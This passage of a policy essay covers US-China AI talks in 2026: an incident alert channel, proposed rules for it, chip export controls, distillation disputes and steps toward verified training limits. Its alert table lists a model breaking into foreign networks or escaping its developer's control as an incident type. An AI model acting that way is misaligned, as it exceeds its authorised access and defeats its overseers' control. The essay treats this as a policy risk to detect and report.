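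Companies could reduce the risk by using Gulf data centers to serve local customers and keeping frontier training and the most valuable weights in their home countries. Forethought's proposal to place data centers abroad so that other countries can enforce a treaty would require the opposite. Leaving data centers exposed in this way helps enforcement once an agreement exists, but before then it mostly helps attackers.

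### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Even with resilient systems, a government needs to talk to the other side to find out whether an intrusion was deliberate. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new channel for talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

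On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating a way for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

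Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their texts are almost identical. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". The American text uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". This difference in terms is harmless in an announcement, but in a treaty it could lead one side to think it had agreed to limit only the most advanced systems.

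The same summit produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because soldiers would probably be the first to respond to an apparent attack.

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

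Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held the dialogue session they had promised for that month. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI start major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, he also talked about chips and trade, but did not mention the alert channel or shared testing methods. Trump said they had also agreed on minimum guardrails without discussing what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

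The military understanding is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. It also would not have prevented the false alarm about the Chinese ship earlier that year, since humans took part at every stage of that mistake.

### What a working alert channel would need

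Berkowitz points out that nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. In mid-November it was still unknown who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He are economic officials, so the channel will also need people who understand AI models and computer intrusions.

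A working channel would need rules on at least the following points. The times are illustrative.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | A model enters a foreign network without permission or escapes its developer's control, or someone steals a frontier model's weights |
| How soon? | A first message within two hours of confirmation, even if facts are missing |
| What does it contain? | The affected systems, technical traces of the intruder, and whether the activity has stopped |
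| Who answers? | Duty officers and technical staff, day and night, with authority to contact AI companies |
| What must the receiver do? | Acknowledge within an hour and hold a joint call within a day |
| What follows? | A written explanation within 30 days |

Reporting an accidental intrusion quickly is better evidence of innocence than explaining it after the victim complains. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese AI company, and Chinese investigators think there is an 80 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Suppose the US government would report a genuine accident 90 percent of the time, but would report its own secret attack as an accident before anyone noticed it only 10 percent of the time. An alert that arrives before the investigators find the intruder should lower their suspicion to about 31 percent. After they complain, a guilty government would perhaps claim it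 was an accident 80 percent of the time, so the same alert should lower their suspicion only to 78 percent.

A government can't report what its companies haven't told it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is fast enough for a regulator but too slow for a hotline. Washington and Beijing would each have to require their developers to report within hours if a model enters a foreign network. The rules should also state that an alert is not an admission of legal fault, or company lawyers will delay it.

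The United States and the Soviet Union set a useful precedent in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement specified which events required notice. In 1987 they added permanent centers to handle notices under their arms control agreements, so officers on both sides got used to exchanging routine messages before they had to send an alarming one.

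China's record with crisis lines is a reason for caution about relying on one for AI. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Chinese officials have sometimes treated such calls as a reward for good behavior, while American officials treat them as a safety measure. An AI channel would be more likely to work if junior duty officers could answer without asking a minister, and if both sides sent regular test messages so that each would notice if the other stopped responding.

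A saboteur might also use the channel to lie, reporting its own attack as an accident, and would be most tempted to do so if alerts always ended the matter. A written explanation should therefore follow each alert, with enough of the model's logs for the other side to check it. Developers could first remove details of their testing methods, though investigators would then have less to check.

### Efforts beyond the two powers

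Other governments have begun to propose their own rules. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

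The shared alerts may still be useful. Companies that signed have promised to warn others if one of their models breaks into a foreign network, and that promise would apply even if the American and Chinese governments were not talking to each other. It is unclear whether a company would warn a Chinese competitor.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for a UN negotiation, but countries might be able to agree first on a common definition of a serious AI incident. The channel between the US and China lacks such a definition, and other countries could use it too.

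China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on the level of risk. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American policy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. These proposals focus much more on access for developing countries than on limits on frontier training. They would support incident alerts and shared tests, but they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a cap on its own largest runs.

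The American government openly opposes strong rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even when he approved the alert channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com version of the report on Bessent's speech. An alert channel is compatible with that position because it doesn't restrict anyone's training. A binding compute limit would restrict training, so its supporters would have to persuade Trump or wait for a different president.

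### Chips, copying and mistrust

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers outside China. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a license, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry.

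These controls slow Chinese developers, so the American government sees them as protecting its lead. They also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese leaders could see a limit on training as one more way to keep their country behind, and chip tracking, which a treaty would need, as a tool for enforcing American export rules. Restricting rented chips can also make Chinese training runs harder to monitor, because American officials can learn more about a Chinese company's run in a foreign data center that uses American hardware than about the same run on Huawei chips in China.

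Washington could offer to ease some export controls in return for notice of large runs or access for inspectors. The lack of orders for the H200 suggests that offering more of the same chips would win few concessions. Better chips might interest Beijing more, but they would speed up China, the rival many American politicians most want to slow. The United States would also struggle to recover the chips if the deal failed.

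The dispute over distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, adds to the mistrust. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models this way on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Both governments have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distilling their models to build competing ones.

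Negotiators should keep this dispute out of the incident channel. If American officials used it to complain about copied models and Chinese officials to complain about export controls, duty officers on both sides would learn to ignore it. The dispute will be harder to keep out of talks on model testing. A useful exchange of test methods reveals something about what each side's models can do, and American companies may not want to share that with a country they accuse of copying them. The two sides could begin with tests for dangers that neither wants to spread, such as help with biological weapons, and share the method without the answers.

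### From alerts to limits

Governments could overcome these obstacles gradually, in four steps that each require more trust than the one before.

| Step | What it makes possible | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Telling an accident from an attack | Both governments agreed to a channel in September 2026 |
| Notice of large runs | Fewer false alarms, and declarations to check | MIRI, as a step toward its treaty |
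| Pledge not to attack declared runs | Openness without fear of helping a saboteur | No such pledge in the reported summit terms |
| Verified limits | Slower training without threats of sabotage | Researchers, including Scher and colleagues and Finke |

Governments could start by telling each other the date, site and rough compute of large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so it accepts the idea of giving notice, at least for missiles.

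In the earlier example, agencies watching 100 sites, two of them dangerous, raised 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. Suppose notices and follow-up questions let them rule out 80 of the 98 harmless sites:

false alarms = 18 × 0.05 = 0.9

chance that an alarm is real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.9) ≈ 67 percent

Without notices, the chance was 27 percent. The improvement depends on the agencies not wrongly clearing a dangerous site, and the owner of such a site would describe it as harmless. Notices are therefore worth more when inspectors can check a few at random, even if there is no limit to enforce.

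A pledge not to attack would give governments a reason to keep sending honest notices. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even in years when their forces fought. Even incomplete lists are useful because each side learns which sites the other considers covered. This kind of pledge fits the mutual restraint and assurances that Mazarr favors between the AI powers.

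Supporters of MAIM would object that a pledge protects the projects they want to deter. Negotiators could partly answer them by limiting the pledge to declared runs and ending the protection if a developer hid what it was training. The pledge would also be much better at preventing missile strikes than hidden sabotage, which a government could continue and deny. A promise alone would not hold in the simplest of Root's models, where sabotage always benefits the saboteur.

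Resilience to sabotage could give each side more reason to keep its promise. In the invented payoffs used earlier to illustrate that model, each player gained one point from sabotage. If backups and better logs reduced that gain by more than one point, each side would do better to keep its promise even if it expected the other to cheat. A government that has already protected its developers can also risk signing earlier, because it loses less if the other side breaks its promise.

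Verified limits need things the other three steps can't supply, including chip records and inspectors with lasting access. But those earlier steps would give both governments some practice with declarations and questions before much depended on the answers. They would also show each government, with fairly little effort, whether the other was serious, since a government that won't answer a test message is unlikely to admit inspectors.

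Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a list of incidents and on who will answer the alerts, without settling anything about chips or limits on training.
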